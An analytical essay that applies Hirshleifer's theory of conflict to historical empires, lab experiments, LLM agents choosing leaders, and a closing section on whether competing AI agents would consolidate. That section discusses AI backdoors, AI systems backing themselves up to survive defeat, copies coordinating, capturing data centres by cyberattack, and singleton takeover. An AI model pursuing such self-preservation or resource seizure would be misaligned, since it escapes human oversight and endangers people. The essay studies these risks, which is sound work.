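Actors who could all gain from a guard may still fail to fund one. Suppose ten farmers can contribute to a guard, and each unit contributed prevents 3 units of theft, spread evenly among them. If everyone contributes 10 units, each saves 30. But a farmer who contributes 1 unit saves only 0.3 from it, so each does better by leaving the others to contribute. Boyce and Bruner (2009) found the same problem in a model of how property rights could arise from anarchy, in which no one contributes when each chooses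 separately.

A king can solve this by collecting a tax, and in Boyce and Bruner's model can eliminate conflict completely. But a king has a reason to keep the whole surplus, so the players have a reason to look for a contract that leaves power with them.

In the example with two actors, neither would accept a protector's rule if it left them with less than the 50 units they have under anarchy, so the protector can ask each for at most half of the 100 units they would produce in peace. That limit no longer applies once they have disarmed. If each needs 20 units to survive, the protector can take the other 80, leaving both worse off than under anarchy. A protector who expects to rule for a long time may take less, because people who keep little of what they produce have little reason to work, but this restraint depends on the protector's self-interest.

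Konrad and Skaperdas modeled a market for protection and found that competition between lords usually makes their subjects worse off. Lords compete for territory with soldiers, whom their subjects pay for, rather than by offering lower prices as companies do. This can use up all the savings from collective protection, leaving people no better off than without a state, and sometimes worse off. Self-government is best for the population in the model, but it is hard to sustain.

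A pact among equals needs a guard that can defeat any single member but not all of them together. Suppose that ten members keep forces of 3 each and set up a guard of 10. The chances of defeating it are:

| | m = 0.5 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 35% | 1% |
| All ten members together | 63% | 99% |

Decisive fighting destroys Hirshleifer's anarchy but makes this arrangement much more secure. At m = 4, a single member has almost no chance of breaking the pact by force, and the guard has almost no chance of defeating all the members. But the members have to act together. If the guard robs one of them and the others stand aside, it can use what it took to grow and then rob the next. Niou and Ordeshook's answer for states that see a neighbour under attack also applies here, so the other members should help the victim before the guard becomes too strong to stop.

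A conqueror, unlike an authority set up by agreement, doesn't have to offer the defeated more than they had under anarchy. In Levine and Modica's 2013 model, competition through conflict favours the societies with the most state power, even if their taxes are inefficiently high and their people are worse off. The parties to a pact can refuse such terms, at least at first.

A pact that both actors consent to can still preserve an inequality that came from a difference in fighting power. In the earlier example, one actor's fighting costs were a quarter of the other's, m was 0.5, and their incomes under anarchy were 107 and 36. Peace would yield 200 units, so both would gain by agreeing to a split of 140 and 60.

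Such terms may not last after the people who accepted them are gone. James Buchanan, who thought that people would contract to create a state, discussed this problem in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*. People who agreed to the terms may feel bound by them even if they come to think them unfair, but those who inherit them may not. If the difference in fighting costs has also disappeared by then, each side could expect about 67 under anarchy. The weaker party's heirs, who receive 60 under the pact, would then gain by breaking it.

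## Tests in history, laboratories and simulations

Hirshleifer's two conditions are hard to test because nobody records how decisive fighting is, or the income below which a state cannot survive. Historians can count how often one state came to dominate the others, but they can't change the weapons used in a war and observe the result. Laboratory experiments let researchers change the rules, but participants play for a few dollars and their survival is not at stake.

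### How often balances failed

Much of the theory of the balance of power comes from modern Europe, where no state managed to conquer all the others. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) compared modern Europe with eight cases from other times and places, including Assyria and its neighbours, ancient India, Rome during its rise, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They examined whether states form alliances and arm themselves against a potential conqueror, and whether this stops it. In case after case, one state came to dominate anyway. Nine scholars from the project reached the same conclusion in a journal article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007).

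Dominance in these cases can mean something weaker than it does in Hirshleifer's model. Kaufman and colleagues use "hegemony" for one state's effective control of another's foreign policy, and they class a system as hierarchical when one state dominates most of it. Rome's system meets this standard, although the Parthian Empire and many German tribes lay outside Roman control. A state might also direct its neighbours' foreign policy but leave them their land and armies. Hirshleifer's model would treat that as a very unequal anarchy, possibly a stable one.

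The choice of cases may also make dominance look more common than it was, since several of them follow the rise of a famous empire. The political scientist David Wilkinson largely avoids this problem in a series of studies, including *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC*, that classify each system at regular intervals using seven types of power structure. *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System* (Wilkinson 2015) classifies the Far East every 25 years from the eleventh century BCE to 1850, which gives more than a hundred observations. Wilkinson found no support for treating a balance among several powers, hegemony or universal empire as the normal state, and his data for India agree. This result fits a theory like Hirshleifer's, in which the outcome depends on changing conditions, better than a theory that predicts the same outcome everywhere,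 although random drift might also produce it.

States may also try to balance and fail. Reviewing four books on the subject, the political scientist Daniel Nexon argued in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* that only a weak version of the theory might survive, in which the pressure to balance need not produce a balance. Kaufman and colleagues suggest several reasons why balancing might fail. States far from the conqueror leave the fighting to those nearby, and when several states want to expand, others struggle to tell which is the real threat. Conquest is also easier when the conqueror can turn captured resources into more power. The last reason is close to Hirshleifer's, because his threshold exists only if land won in one round supports fighting in the next.

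### The first Chinese empire

The best-documented collapse of a balance of power among these cases took place in China before 221 BCE. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) begins in 656 BCE, when several independent states competed in what is now northern and central China. Over the next three and a half centuries, five of them tried to dominate the rest. Each overreached or faced an opposing alliance or a stronger neighbour, much as balance-of-power theory predicts.

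Qin, a western state, was weaker than its main rivals for most of that time. Between 656 and 357 BCE it started only 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power. From 356 BCE its rulers granted land to all registered men, taxed almost everything above subsistence, introduced universal conscription, and built an administration that reached individual households. By one estimate, taxes took nearly two thirds of what a household produced. Between 356 and 221 BCE, Qin started 51 of the 95 wars that involved a great power and won 47 of those 51.

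Qin's gains accumulated. It took nearby land first and used it as a base for the next campaign, which reduced the disadvantage of fighting far from home. It turned conquered states into prefectures where it could collect taxes and conscript soldiers. It also killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that the losing state could not easily recover. Hirshleifer's balance corrects itself only if the smaller actor can win land back, and these killings destroyed that ability.

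The other states could have stopped Qin if they had fought together, but they formed only eight alliances in response to its 51 wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat it without ending its rise. Qin's six potential victims also fought 27 of the 95 wars among themselves. Until 284 BCE another state, Qi, looked at least as dangerous as Qin, so these wars were not simply shortsighted. Qin also paid its enemies to desert each other. In 312 BCE it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory to leave an alliance with Qi, but handed over only 6 *li* after he left. Chu attacked in anger, lost, and had to give up 600 *li* and two cities of its own.

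By 257 BCE Qin held about half of the territory. In the simple model of alliances with m above 1 and no destruction, even a united opposition stops being a deterrent at this point. But land was not an exact measure of strength, and ten years later an alliance under a general from the state of Wei still drove Qin's army back. Qin bribed Wei officials to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, the king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. Qin then conquered the six remaining states one at a time between 230 and 221 BCE.

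This history fits the theory of conquest in that the conqueror defeated its rivals separately, victory became easier as it grew, and the fighting went on until one ruler was left. But we also need to explain why this did not happen three centuries earlier. Hui points to the reforms, which changed how well a state could turn land and people into armies. In the notation used for economies of scale, they raised s. Battles may also have become more decisive over the same period, but Hui's account does not depend on this.

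### Why Europe stayed divided

Hui argues that the reverse happened in Europe, where the strongest powers of the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, France and the Habsburgs, weakened themselves by how they paid for their wars. They hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices. Lenders took control of future taxes as security, and office-holders kept part of what they collected. When the money ran out, mercenaries mutinied or their commanders went over to the enemy. A ruler who won a province could seldom hold it or use it to raise a larger army, so wars often ended with borders close to where they began.

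Suppose m was 1.5 in both China and Europe. If a state that doubled its land gained only 50 per cent more fighting power, s would be 0.585 and the product sm would be 0.88, low enough for a balance to correct itself. If its fighting power doubled too, sm would be 1.5 and the balance would collapse. Equally decisive battles could then have produced an empire in one place and a lasting group of states in the other.

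Prussia, Russia and revolutionary France later carried out reforms like Qin's. France introduced universal conscription, put its taxes under national control and promoted people on merit. By 1810 Napoleon was close to dominating continental Europe. Hui suggests several reasons why he failed where Qin succeeded. Qin's methods improved on familiar ones and did not look very threatening at first, whereas the French reforms were so sudden that other states recognised the danger at once. Many of the states Napoleon conquered also had too little administration for him to run them as provinces.

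Levine and Modica instead attributed Europe's survival to England's ability to help the weaker side while protected by the sea. Kaufman and colleagues mention a third explanation, from the historian Ludwig Dehio, that powers from the edge of the system, such as Russia and later the United States, repeatedly restored the balance. England and Russia both fought Napoleon, and France had both a new army and weakly governed conquests, so his defeat is consistent with all three explanations. The two systems Hui compares also differed in almost everything, from geography to weapons and diplomatic customs. European armies, for instance, did not slaughter defeated troops as Qin did. Hui does not claim that either outcome was inevitable, and thinks that the outcome in China may have remained undecided until the alliance of 247 BCE broke up.

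### Inferring decisiveness from the result

Qin won 47 of 51 wars, but that record alone doesn't show whether m was above or below Hirshleifer's threshold, because in the ratio form the odds of winning depend on both m and the relative size of the armies. If Qin usually brought twice its opponent's force, its record implies an m of about 3.6. If it brought five times as much, m was about 1.5, and if it brought twelve times as much, m was just under 1. Qin also chose when to fight and often attacked states that were already at war with someone else, which could also have raised its win rate.

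The growth of an empire is no better as evidence. If a state's lead in land over its rival rises from 10 to 27 per cent in five rounds at equal fighting shares, the product sm is 1.2. This growth would result from decisive battles (m = 1.2 and s = 1) or from indecisive battles between states with large economies of scale (m = 0.6 and s = 2). If the leading state had a higher fighting share than its rival, its lead could grow this much even with sm below 1.

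Inferring decisive fighting from the rise of an empire and then using it to explain that rise is circular. To avoid this, historians would have to estimate m, the decisiveness of fighting, from something other than the final outcome, such as the sizes of armies before battles that the eventual conqueror did not choose. They could then check whether systems with higher estimates collapsed more often. Existing estimates from battles and wars are too uncertain for this, since some reasonable methods put m below 1 and others put it above 1.

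### Producers and predators in the laboratory

In a laboratory experiment, the rules of the game specify the technology of conflict, so the experimenter doesn't have to infer it. In 1998 Yvonne Durham, Hirshleifer and Vernon Smith had pairs of people divide their resources between production and appropriation. Duffy and Kim (2003) report in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* that participants produced less when the technology of predation favoured appropriation more. Under some technologies, the partners' incomes were also less unequal than their starting resources, as Hirshleifer's paradox of power predicts. In 2001 Carter and Anderton ran a similar experiment in which one player chose a level of defence and the other saw it before deciding how much to take. Making predation more effective relative to defence changed the amount of predation, as the theory predicted.

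The 1998 experiment comes closest to a direct test of decisiveness. It tests how people respond to a technology of conflict, but not whether the balance between them would collapse at m = 1. Testing that would require the winner of each round to start the next one stronger and the loser to start it weaker.

Duffy and Kim ran an experiment with larger groups. In each of 30 rounds, ten students chose to be producers or predators, under the neutral labels "Type B" and "Type A". Producers also chose how much of their time to spend on defence. Predators took a share of everything produced, and the rules gave their effort 3.4 times the weight of defence. A producer therefore earned more than a predator only if producers spent more than 3.4 times as long on defence as on production. If they spent 80 per cent of their time on defence, this ratio was 4 and producers earned more, but at 70 per cent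 it was 2.3 and they did not.

In the predicted equilibrium, seven of the ten players are predators and the three producers spend 70 per cent of their time on defence. Each predator earns 60 cents per round and each producer 41 cents. A producer who became a predator would earn only 38 cents, because there would be less to take and more predators to share it. Together, the ten players earn less than a tenth of what they would earn if all produced and nobody needed defence.

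Two of the three groups came fairly close to this outcome. In the last ten rounds, one of them had 7.1 predators on average, and its producers spent 70 per cent of their time on defence. The third group defended too little, averaging only 29 per cent over the same rounds, and usually had eight or more predators. In rounds 8 and 30, all ten of its members chose predation, so nobody produced anything.

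Duffy and Kim call these rounds amorphy, although people in Hirshleifer's amorphy still have something to live on. The outcome did not last, because when everyone else is a predator, a person earns more by producing than by preying, so somebody has a reason to start producing again. Each of the two more successful groups had one member who produced in all of the last ten rounds, and the third had none. With only three groups, that may be a coincidence.

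In three further sessions, an eleventh participant acted as the government and decided how much time all producers had to spend on defence. This solved a free-riding problem, since part of the benefit of each producer's defence had gone to the other producers. By about the tenth round, the governments had found that 80 per cent of producers' time was enough to deter predation. In the last ten rounds they chose 79 per cent on average, and an average of only 0.57 of the ten players were predators. At 80 per cent with no predators, everyone earns $1.20 per round, at least twice as much as under anarchy.

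All three governments also tried partial disarmament, reducing defence to 70 per cent in the hope that everyone would keep producing and the whole group would be richer. Each time, between four and eight players became predators. This supports the claim that an unarmed peace fails without enforcement, even when all the players would gain from it.

The experiment shows less about how people come to be ruled, because Duffy and Kim picked the government at random. It did not have to win its position by force, and the players could not refuse it. It was also paid the same as a producer, so it could gain nothing by exploiting the others. The players' better results therefore show the value of having one person decide on defence for everyone when that person shares the producers' interests.

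### States on a grid

In computer simulations, unlike in these laboratory games, a state can keep the territory it wins and use it in the next war. In 1977 the political scientists Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka built an early model of this kind, in which states fought over a grid of hexagons. Lars-Erik Cederman developed the approach in the 1990s and argued in *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997) that fierce competition for power among simulated states can end with one dominant state instead of a balance.

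In a more recent simulation by Dmitry Brizhinev, Nathan Ryan and Roger Bradbury (2018), dominance also varied in how long it lasted. According to The Strategist's *Modelling the Trump effect*, a very rich hegemon emerged in a competitive version of the simulated world and survived for a long time. All the middle powers together could not match its wealth. Another version had more middle powers, which were more assertive, and even the weakest states became richer. Hegemons still appeared there and were much wealthier while they lasted.

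Such results show that competition among states need not restore a balance. They cannot establish how likely a dominant power is in the real world, because the outcome follows from the rules the programmer chose. Even a rule that looks minor may be crucial. For instance, if each battle is over a single hexagon, the larger side may gain on average even at a low m, as in Levine and Modica's contests over one unit of land. The simulation could then end in an empire even though fighting is indecisive.

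### Language models that choose their leaders

Researchers have also replaced human participants with language models. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Gordon Dai and colleagues gave the agents psychological drives and placed them in a simulated world where they had to survive. The agents at first fought without restraint, then handed authority to an absolute sovereign and lived in peace, much as Thomas Hobbes had described in the seventeenth century. The models of 2024 were far weaker than today's, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. Better models would not remove a second problem, which is that language models learn from text in which Hobbes's argument is very familiar. The agents may have followed a well-known story instead of discovering that submission served their interests.

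In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) gave their agents a more abstract problem that does not resemble any famous text. Each agent can remain independent or join a group and delegate its decisions to a leader. Every group pays a fee of 1 per round regardless of size, and its members split the fee equally, which creates an economy of scale. A delegate also loses 0.6 per round by giving up control, so its total loss per round is 1.1 in a group of two and about 0.93 in a group of three. Since an independent agent pays the whole fee of 1, a group needs at least three members to be worth joining.

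A leader can exploit any delegate by taking 0.4 from it in each round. Groups are fixed for five rounds at a time, after which an exploited delegate leaves. The leader then shares the fee with one fewer person, which makes little difference in a large group. The next table compares the leader's gain from exploiting one delegate for five rounds with the loss from that delegate's departure. All the figures account for a 99 per cent chance that the game continues after each round. The last column gives the loss if the leader finds a replacement after another five rounds.

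| Group size | Gain from exploitation | Cost if the delegate is never replaced | Cost if replaced after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.96 | 15.85 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 1.96 | 2.26 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 1.96 | 1.70 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 1.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

If leaders cannot replace the delegates they lose, they gain from exploitation only in groups of eight or more. Thirty agents would therefore need at least five groups for everyone to belong to one without any leader having a reason to exploit them. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call an arrangement with several such groups polycentric. They prove when it is necessary, but not that self-interested agents will create it.

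Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran five matched pairs of simulations. Each simulation had 30 agents, all copies of GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of two OpenAI models in the study. In each pair, one simulation began with a randomly chosen agent leading all the others, and the second began with 30 independent agents. Both used the same random draws and ran for 20 periods of five rounds. The researchers counted a period as polycentric if at least two groups had between three and seven members.

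| | Started with one leader | Started independent |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric periods | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Time agents spent in groups of three to seven | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Time delegates were exploited, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Leaders' share of the gains from delegation | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Every simulation became polycentric at some point, including those that started with a single leader, but none became stable. Groups grew to as many as 14 members because each member paid a lower fee in a larger group. Leaders then exploited some of their delegates, who left to join or found other groups. The count of polycentric periods overstates how orderly the simulations were, since agents spent over 70 per cent of their time outside groups of the size that the theory recommends. Delegation saved resources overall, but leaders took nearly all the gains. In the simulations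 that began with one leader, leaders took more than the total saved, so the delegates as a whole would have been better off independent.

Starting with dispersed authority seems to have helped delegates somewhat. But there were only five pairs, and decisions within a simulation depend on one another, so Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe the differences without generalising from them.

They also gave the larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the situations that Luna had faced, without revealing what Luna had done. Sol volunteered to lead in 99 per cent of cases and Luna in 97 per cent. Sol began exploiting additional delegates in 42 per cent of 1,988 situations, compared with 32 per cent for Luna. The gap was wider in simulations that had started with independent agents, at 44 per cent for Sol and 28 per cent for Luna. Since Sol's answers had no effect on what happened next, the comparison does not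 show how a society of Sol agents would develop.

In the cases where Sol exploited delegates and Luna did not, Luna's explanations mostly concerned the higher fees that would follow if delegates left, while Sol's mostly concerned the chance that other members would soon replace them. These explanations may not reveal what caused the decisions, but Sol's reasoning fits the simulation's rules better than the theory's assumption that the loss of a delegate is permanent. The limit of seven members holds only under that assumption. In the simulation, a former member had a one-half chance of regaining the option to return before each later choice of group, and other agents could join in the meantime. A leader who expects to replace a delegate after five rounds gains from exploitation in any group of three or more (first table, last column).

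### What the rules and prompts contributed

The prompt told every agent to maximise its own total payoff and said that all the others were doing the same. It also called exploitation "alternative treatment", which removed the word's moral meaning. A high rate of exploitation under these instructions is evidence of how well a model pursues a goal it is given, but little evidence of whether it would exploit people if its instructions left the choice open. Better calculation does not fully explain Sol's behaviour, though. Exploiting a delegate yields the highest payoff when it starts in the first of the five rounds, yet Sol differed from Luna mainly by starting to exploit more delegates in the second, third and fourth.

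The payoffs also explain why nearly every agent volunteered to lead. In a group of seven, an honest leader loses 0.14 per round and a delegate loses 0.74, because only the delegate is penalized for giving up control. A leader whom nobody joins loses 1, the same as an independent agent. An agent therefore has reason to volunteer even if it doesn't want to exploit anyone or hold power for its own sake.

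Other rules made it hard for one leader to stay in control. Exploited delegates had to leave at the end of each five-round period, whether or not an agent would have chosen to. The largest group in which exploitation would not benefit the leader would fall from seven members to three if groups were fixed for 20 rounds at a time, and rise to 16 if delegates could leave after every round. If a leader could take only 0.02 per round from a delegate instead of 0.4, the threat of permanently losing a delegate would protect everyone in a single group of 30, so several centres would not be necessary.

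More important for Hirshleifer's theory, agents in this simulation could not use force. A leader could not attack another group, stop an exploited delegate from leaving, or spend its winnings on gaining control of more agents. No agent could fall below a survival minimum. Concentrated authority repeatedly broke up, partly because one period's gains brought no advantage in the next, whereas Qin's victories gave it more soldiers. The study therefore tests whether the freedom to leave restrains leaders chosen by the agents, not whether armed rivals can remain independent.

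Other recent work with language models also studies something closer to delegation than to conquest. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite three papers from 2026. One introduces elected leaders into groups of agents, and another examines hierarchy, elections and oversight among agents that contribute to a public good. The third compares repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts as ways to sustain cooperation.

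An experiment on Hirshleifer's question would need different rules. Agents would hold land, divide it in each round according to their fighting effort, and start the next round with what they had won. The experimenter could set m at 0.5 in some runs and 2 in others, with and without a survival minimum, while keeping the prompt the same. Letting agents delegate would show whether they choose a ruler before one of them is strong enough to impose its rule.

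## Whether many AI agents would stay many

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Suppose such agents controlled money, computers and weapons, and no authority could effectively stop them from taking these from one another. That would be anarchy in Hirshleifer's sense, and his conditions would apply to them as they do to states or gangs. But an AI agent can copy itself, which makes the contestants harder to count.

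### Copies, developers and coalitions

In Hirshleifer's model, an actor is anything that makes a single decision about what share of its resources to devote to fighting and keeps what it wins. Two copies of an AI model therefore count as one actor if neither would arm against the other and each could use what the other captured.

| Unit | What makes it one actor | What splits it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy | It runs on its own instructions | Its subprograms pursue different goals |
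| A model family, meaning all copies of one model | The copies share a goal and pool their gains | Rival users give them opposed instructions |
| A developer | The company can redirect or switch off all its models | Some of its models escape its control |
| A coalition | Its members share goals or can enforce an agreement | A member expects to gain by leaving |

Consolidation can happen at one of these levels and not at another. If one of three developers bought the other two, millions of copies might keep working for different customers, but a single company could redirect them all. Separate developers may also depend on the same infrastructure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that a few cloud providers control the computers that AI development needs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how an engineer or a cyberattack could insert a backdoor, a secret means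 of control, into a powerful AI system. One person could then secretly control systems that had seemed independent.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxes and territory. A dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be one, but so could a democratic world republic containing many different independent agents. Bostrom even counts a world in which all advanced agents have come to share the same basic values. A singleton therefore need not be a dominant power that has taken everyone else's resources.

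Whether copies of one model would stay united is disputed. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, argues that the parts of an AI system have the same interests as the whole and so never betray it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects an AI that delegates work to other AIs to face the same problem as a chief executive whose departments pursue their own interests. Much depends on how the goal is worded. Two copies that both aim to cure a disease have the same interest, but two copies that each aim to enrich their own client do not.

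The number of contenders also affects how resources are divided. Suppose m = 1/2, and two AI agents have equal resources and devote the same share of them to fighting. One fights as a single force. The other divides its effort equally among four copies that fight separately and pool their winnings. Each copy has a quarter of the rival's effort, but at m = 1/2 this counts for half as much as the rival's full effort, so the four together count for twice as much as the rival. They hold two thirds of the resources after one round and four fifths in the long run.

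Whenever m is below 1, Hirshleifer's balance pulls all contenders towards equal holdings, so an agent that fields four times as many contenders ends up with four times as much. At m = 2, dividing would be a mistake, because the four copies together would hold only a fifth of the resources after one round. The advantage at low m also requires the copies to succeed or fail independently, because four copies that share blind spots and fail on the same occasions are no better than one.

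### Break-ins, backups and surprise

Cyberattacks are an obvious way for AI agents to fight. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled a search for software flaws. An attacker and a defender each find some of the N flaws in a system at random, and the defender repairs those it finds. Flaws that only the attacker knows about are called zero days. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender D, the attacker can expect to have

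A × (N − D)/N

zero days. The table applies this to a system with 100 flaws and adds the chance that the attacker has at least one.

| Flaws found by each side | Expected zero days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90 | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

When both sides search more for software flaws, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, where small armies leave gaps in the line and large ones fill it. They doubt that it extends to missile defence, because a defender probably cannot fill the sky with interceptors. AI tools that find flaws automatically could quickly increase how much both sides search, but defenders benefit in the end only if they find flaws faster than programmers create new ones.

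An attacker that needs just one flaw is in a strong position even when the defender has found almost all of them. If each side finds 99 of 100 flaws, the one the defender missed is probably among those the attacker found. Defenders do better when both sides search with similar tools, because they then tend to find and repair the same flaws that the attacker finds.

A strong attack is different from a high m. Once an attacker is nearly certain to get in, more effort hardly improves its chances, so m may be low. But if one break-in is enough to take everything, a balance cannot last even if m is very low. Two agents that can each break into the other are in this position, and the one that strikes first may win even if it is the weaker one. Garfinkel and Dafoe set this first-strike advantage aside as a separate subject.

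Encryption and dispersal may help prevent one agent from dominating the rest. Bostrom thought that wider use of cryptography might make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, adds that AI systems may be able to back themselves up in ways that people cannot. A victor would then have to find every copy to eliminate a rival. But a stored copy can't act until it has computers to run on again, so a defeated AI might survive for years without competing.

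Backups may also weaken deterrence. Carlsmith points out that mutually assured destruction needs a "return address", a place the victim can strike back at, and an AI might not have one. Being able to hide therefore helps an AI survive losing a war, but it also makes starting one less risky.

A large lead in technology could matter more than any of this. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues from the 1991 Gulf War that a lead of 20 to 30 years can be decisive. The Iraqi army was about as large as the American-led coalition's and had time to dig in, but it lost the ground war in 100 hours. The paper predicts that advanced AI will compress decades of military progress into a short time.

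This example concerns the quality of the forces, and m could have been high or low. In Hirshleifer's steady state with equal fighting shares, a side whose effort is ten times as effective as its rival's, unit for unit, ends up with about 91 per cent of the resources even at m = 1/2. But this division depends on the advantage lasting. If the rival survived and caught up after a few years, the division would move back towards equality.

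### Computers that survive capture

Conquest is more attractive when the attacker can capture resources intact. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyberattack can give the attacker control of a country's military power, whereas other kinds of attack only disable it. The same could apply to the data centres on which AI agents run. An attacker with a stolen password may be able to take over a working data centre that a missile would have destroyed.

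The conquest model can show how much this matters. Suppose an agent with x data centres attacks one with y. If it wins, it keeps its own and can use a fraction c of the loser's, and if it loses, it has nothing. Under the ratio form, the attack raises its expected holdings only if

c > (y/x)^(m−1)

Suppose three agents have 50, 30 and 20 data centres, can all reach one another, and care only about their expected number of working data centres. Let m = 2. If captured data centres work as well as before (c = 1), the agents fight until one is left. If the largest moves first, it attacks the smallest and then the other, and ends up with about 73 data centres on average.

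Now suppose that every owner installs a lock that ruins most of the chips when somebody else takes over, so that c = 0.3. If the largest agent attacks the smallest, it can expect to end up with about 48 data centres, fewer than the 50 it already has. No other attack would increase the attacker's expected holdings either, so all three agents survive. The agents, their resources and the decisiveness of fighting are the same as before, so the lock alone prevents the conquest.

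The largest agent starts to gain from attacking the smallest once more than 40 per cent of captured data centres remain usable. When this share, c, is between 0.4 and 1, the result can depend on who moves first. At c = 0.9, for instance, the middle agent might conquer the smallest first and have 48 data centres against the largest agent's 50. Neither would then gain from another war.

Such a lock has to work automatically, because an agent gains nothing by ruining its chips once it has lost. The lock also fails if the attacker can steal the key.

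Stealing an AI model differs from capturing a data centre because the victim keeps its own copy. A contender that steals from the leader therefore narrows the gap without eliminating anyone, which helps keep the number of contenders up. If the leader steals from the others, it may widen its lead.

Less destructive wars might also be less bad for those who live through them. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds that states are best off when defence has a large advantage, and worst off when attack has a moderate one, because they then need many weapons to deter attacks and the wars that still happen are large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and do little damage. These findings are about welfare, however, and even a war like that can leave a single winner.

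### Copying, growth and shared suppliers

Economies of scale in fighting can make a balance collapse even when m is below 1, and AI agents may have larger economies of scale than people do. To double in size, a human organisation has to recruit and train new members, some of whom will work mainly for themselves. An AI agent that doubles its computing power can run twice as many copies of itself, and Carlsmith expects copies to coordinate and share information much better than groups of people. If this raised s from 0.9 to 1.3, a stable balance at m = 0.8 would become unstable, because sm would rise from 0.72 to 1.04.

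Computers are harder to copy than software. Carlsmith notes that a single chip factory costs billions of dollars, and that research may have to wait for physical experiments. AI agents would also depend on many of the same suppliers. If one company makes a machine that every chip factory needs, an agent that wants to grow has to keep trading with that company or spend years developing a replacement. The supplier helps keep the agents equal if it sells to all of them, but it could make one agent dominant by siding with it.

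An agent or a country might also pull ahead without fighting. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any work that people can. Economic output could then pay for more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, and growth would get faster and faster. The essay illustrates this with an equation for output Y at time t:

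Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. Suppose that two blocs begin with 60 and 40 per cent of world output and do not trade. The equation makes the larger bloc's output infinite at a certain date. This cannot happen, but the approach to that date shows how a lead could grow. The larger bloc has 67 per cent of world output halfway to that date, 86 per cent after nine tenths of the time, and 98 per cent after 99 hundredths. If both blocs grew exponentially at the same rate, its share would stay at 60 per cent.

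Trade changes who can outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, the other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster. A bloc that cuts itself off needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks AI could take the United States past half, because Britain's share of world output grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. It also thinks the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

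But countries that are behind can copy the leader's inventions, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Forethought concludes in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that the leading country could probably do so only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. That would mean forbidding its own companies to make very profitable sales. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay argues that secrets will be much easier to keep once AIs have replaced human researchers, because no person will be left to leak them. This may be true of research, but competitors can still take physical products apart.

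Members of a dominant bloc might also hesitate to leave others behind for fear of being left behind later themselves. If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A similar fear keeps states from helping a conqueror in Niou and Ordeshook's theory. Forethought suspects that a shared ideology could overcome the bloc members' fear, and that a single country's government could forbid its citizens to split off.

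Forethought considers it unlikely but plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. If a company acquired factories and robots worth $1 trillion and doubled them every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. At one doubling per year, the essay's original estimate for the period just after AGI, they would be worth only about $1.7 trillion after the same nine months.

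### Cheap to run, expensive to train

Hirshleifer's survival minimum has no single counterpart for AI agents. Running an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one that matches the most capable models, so an agent may be able to survive on an income much too low for it to keep up.

Suppose that identical agents share 100 units of computing power, and that each needs 1 unit to keep running and 15 to train competitive successors. Hirshleifer's condition for survival then gives two different limits:

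| m | Agents that can keep running | Agents that can stay at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 2 |

If 50 agents shared the 100 units, none would have enough to train a successor. An agent that did have enough would gain an advantage in quality, which could grow into dominance. Many AI agents might therefore survive even though only two or three have much power.

Cheaper training would raise the second limit. Wu notes that if a small team or even one person could build an AI capable of improving itself, many independent and secret projects might appear, and a leader could hardly suppress rivals it did not know about. But the leader would save money too, and if it spent the savings on larger models, rivals' cost of keeping up might not fall.

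### A narrow gap between developers

At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. The leading developers also have stronger unreleased models, so the gaps between their public models may not show how far apart the developers are.

The gap between countries is wider than the gap between the top companies. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) identifies clear national leaders in investment, performance and adoption, and says the aim is American dominance. Copying may have kept this gap from growing further. Forethought's example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose developers copied and improved on training techniques from American companies.

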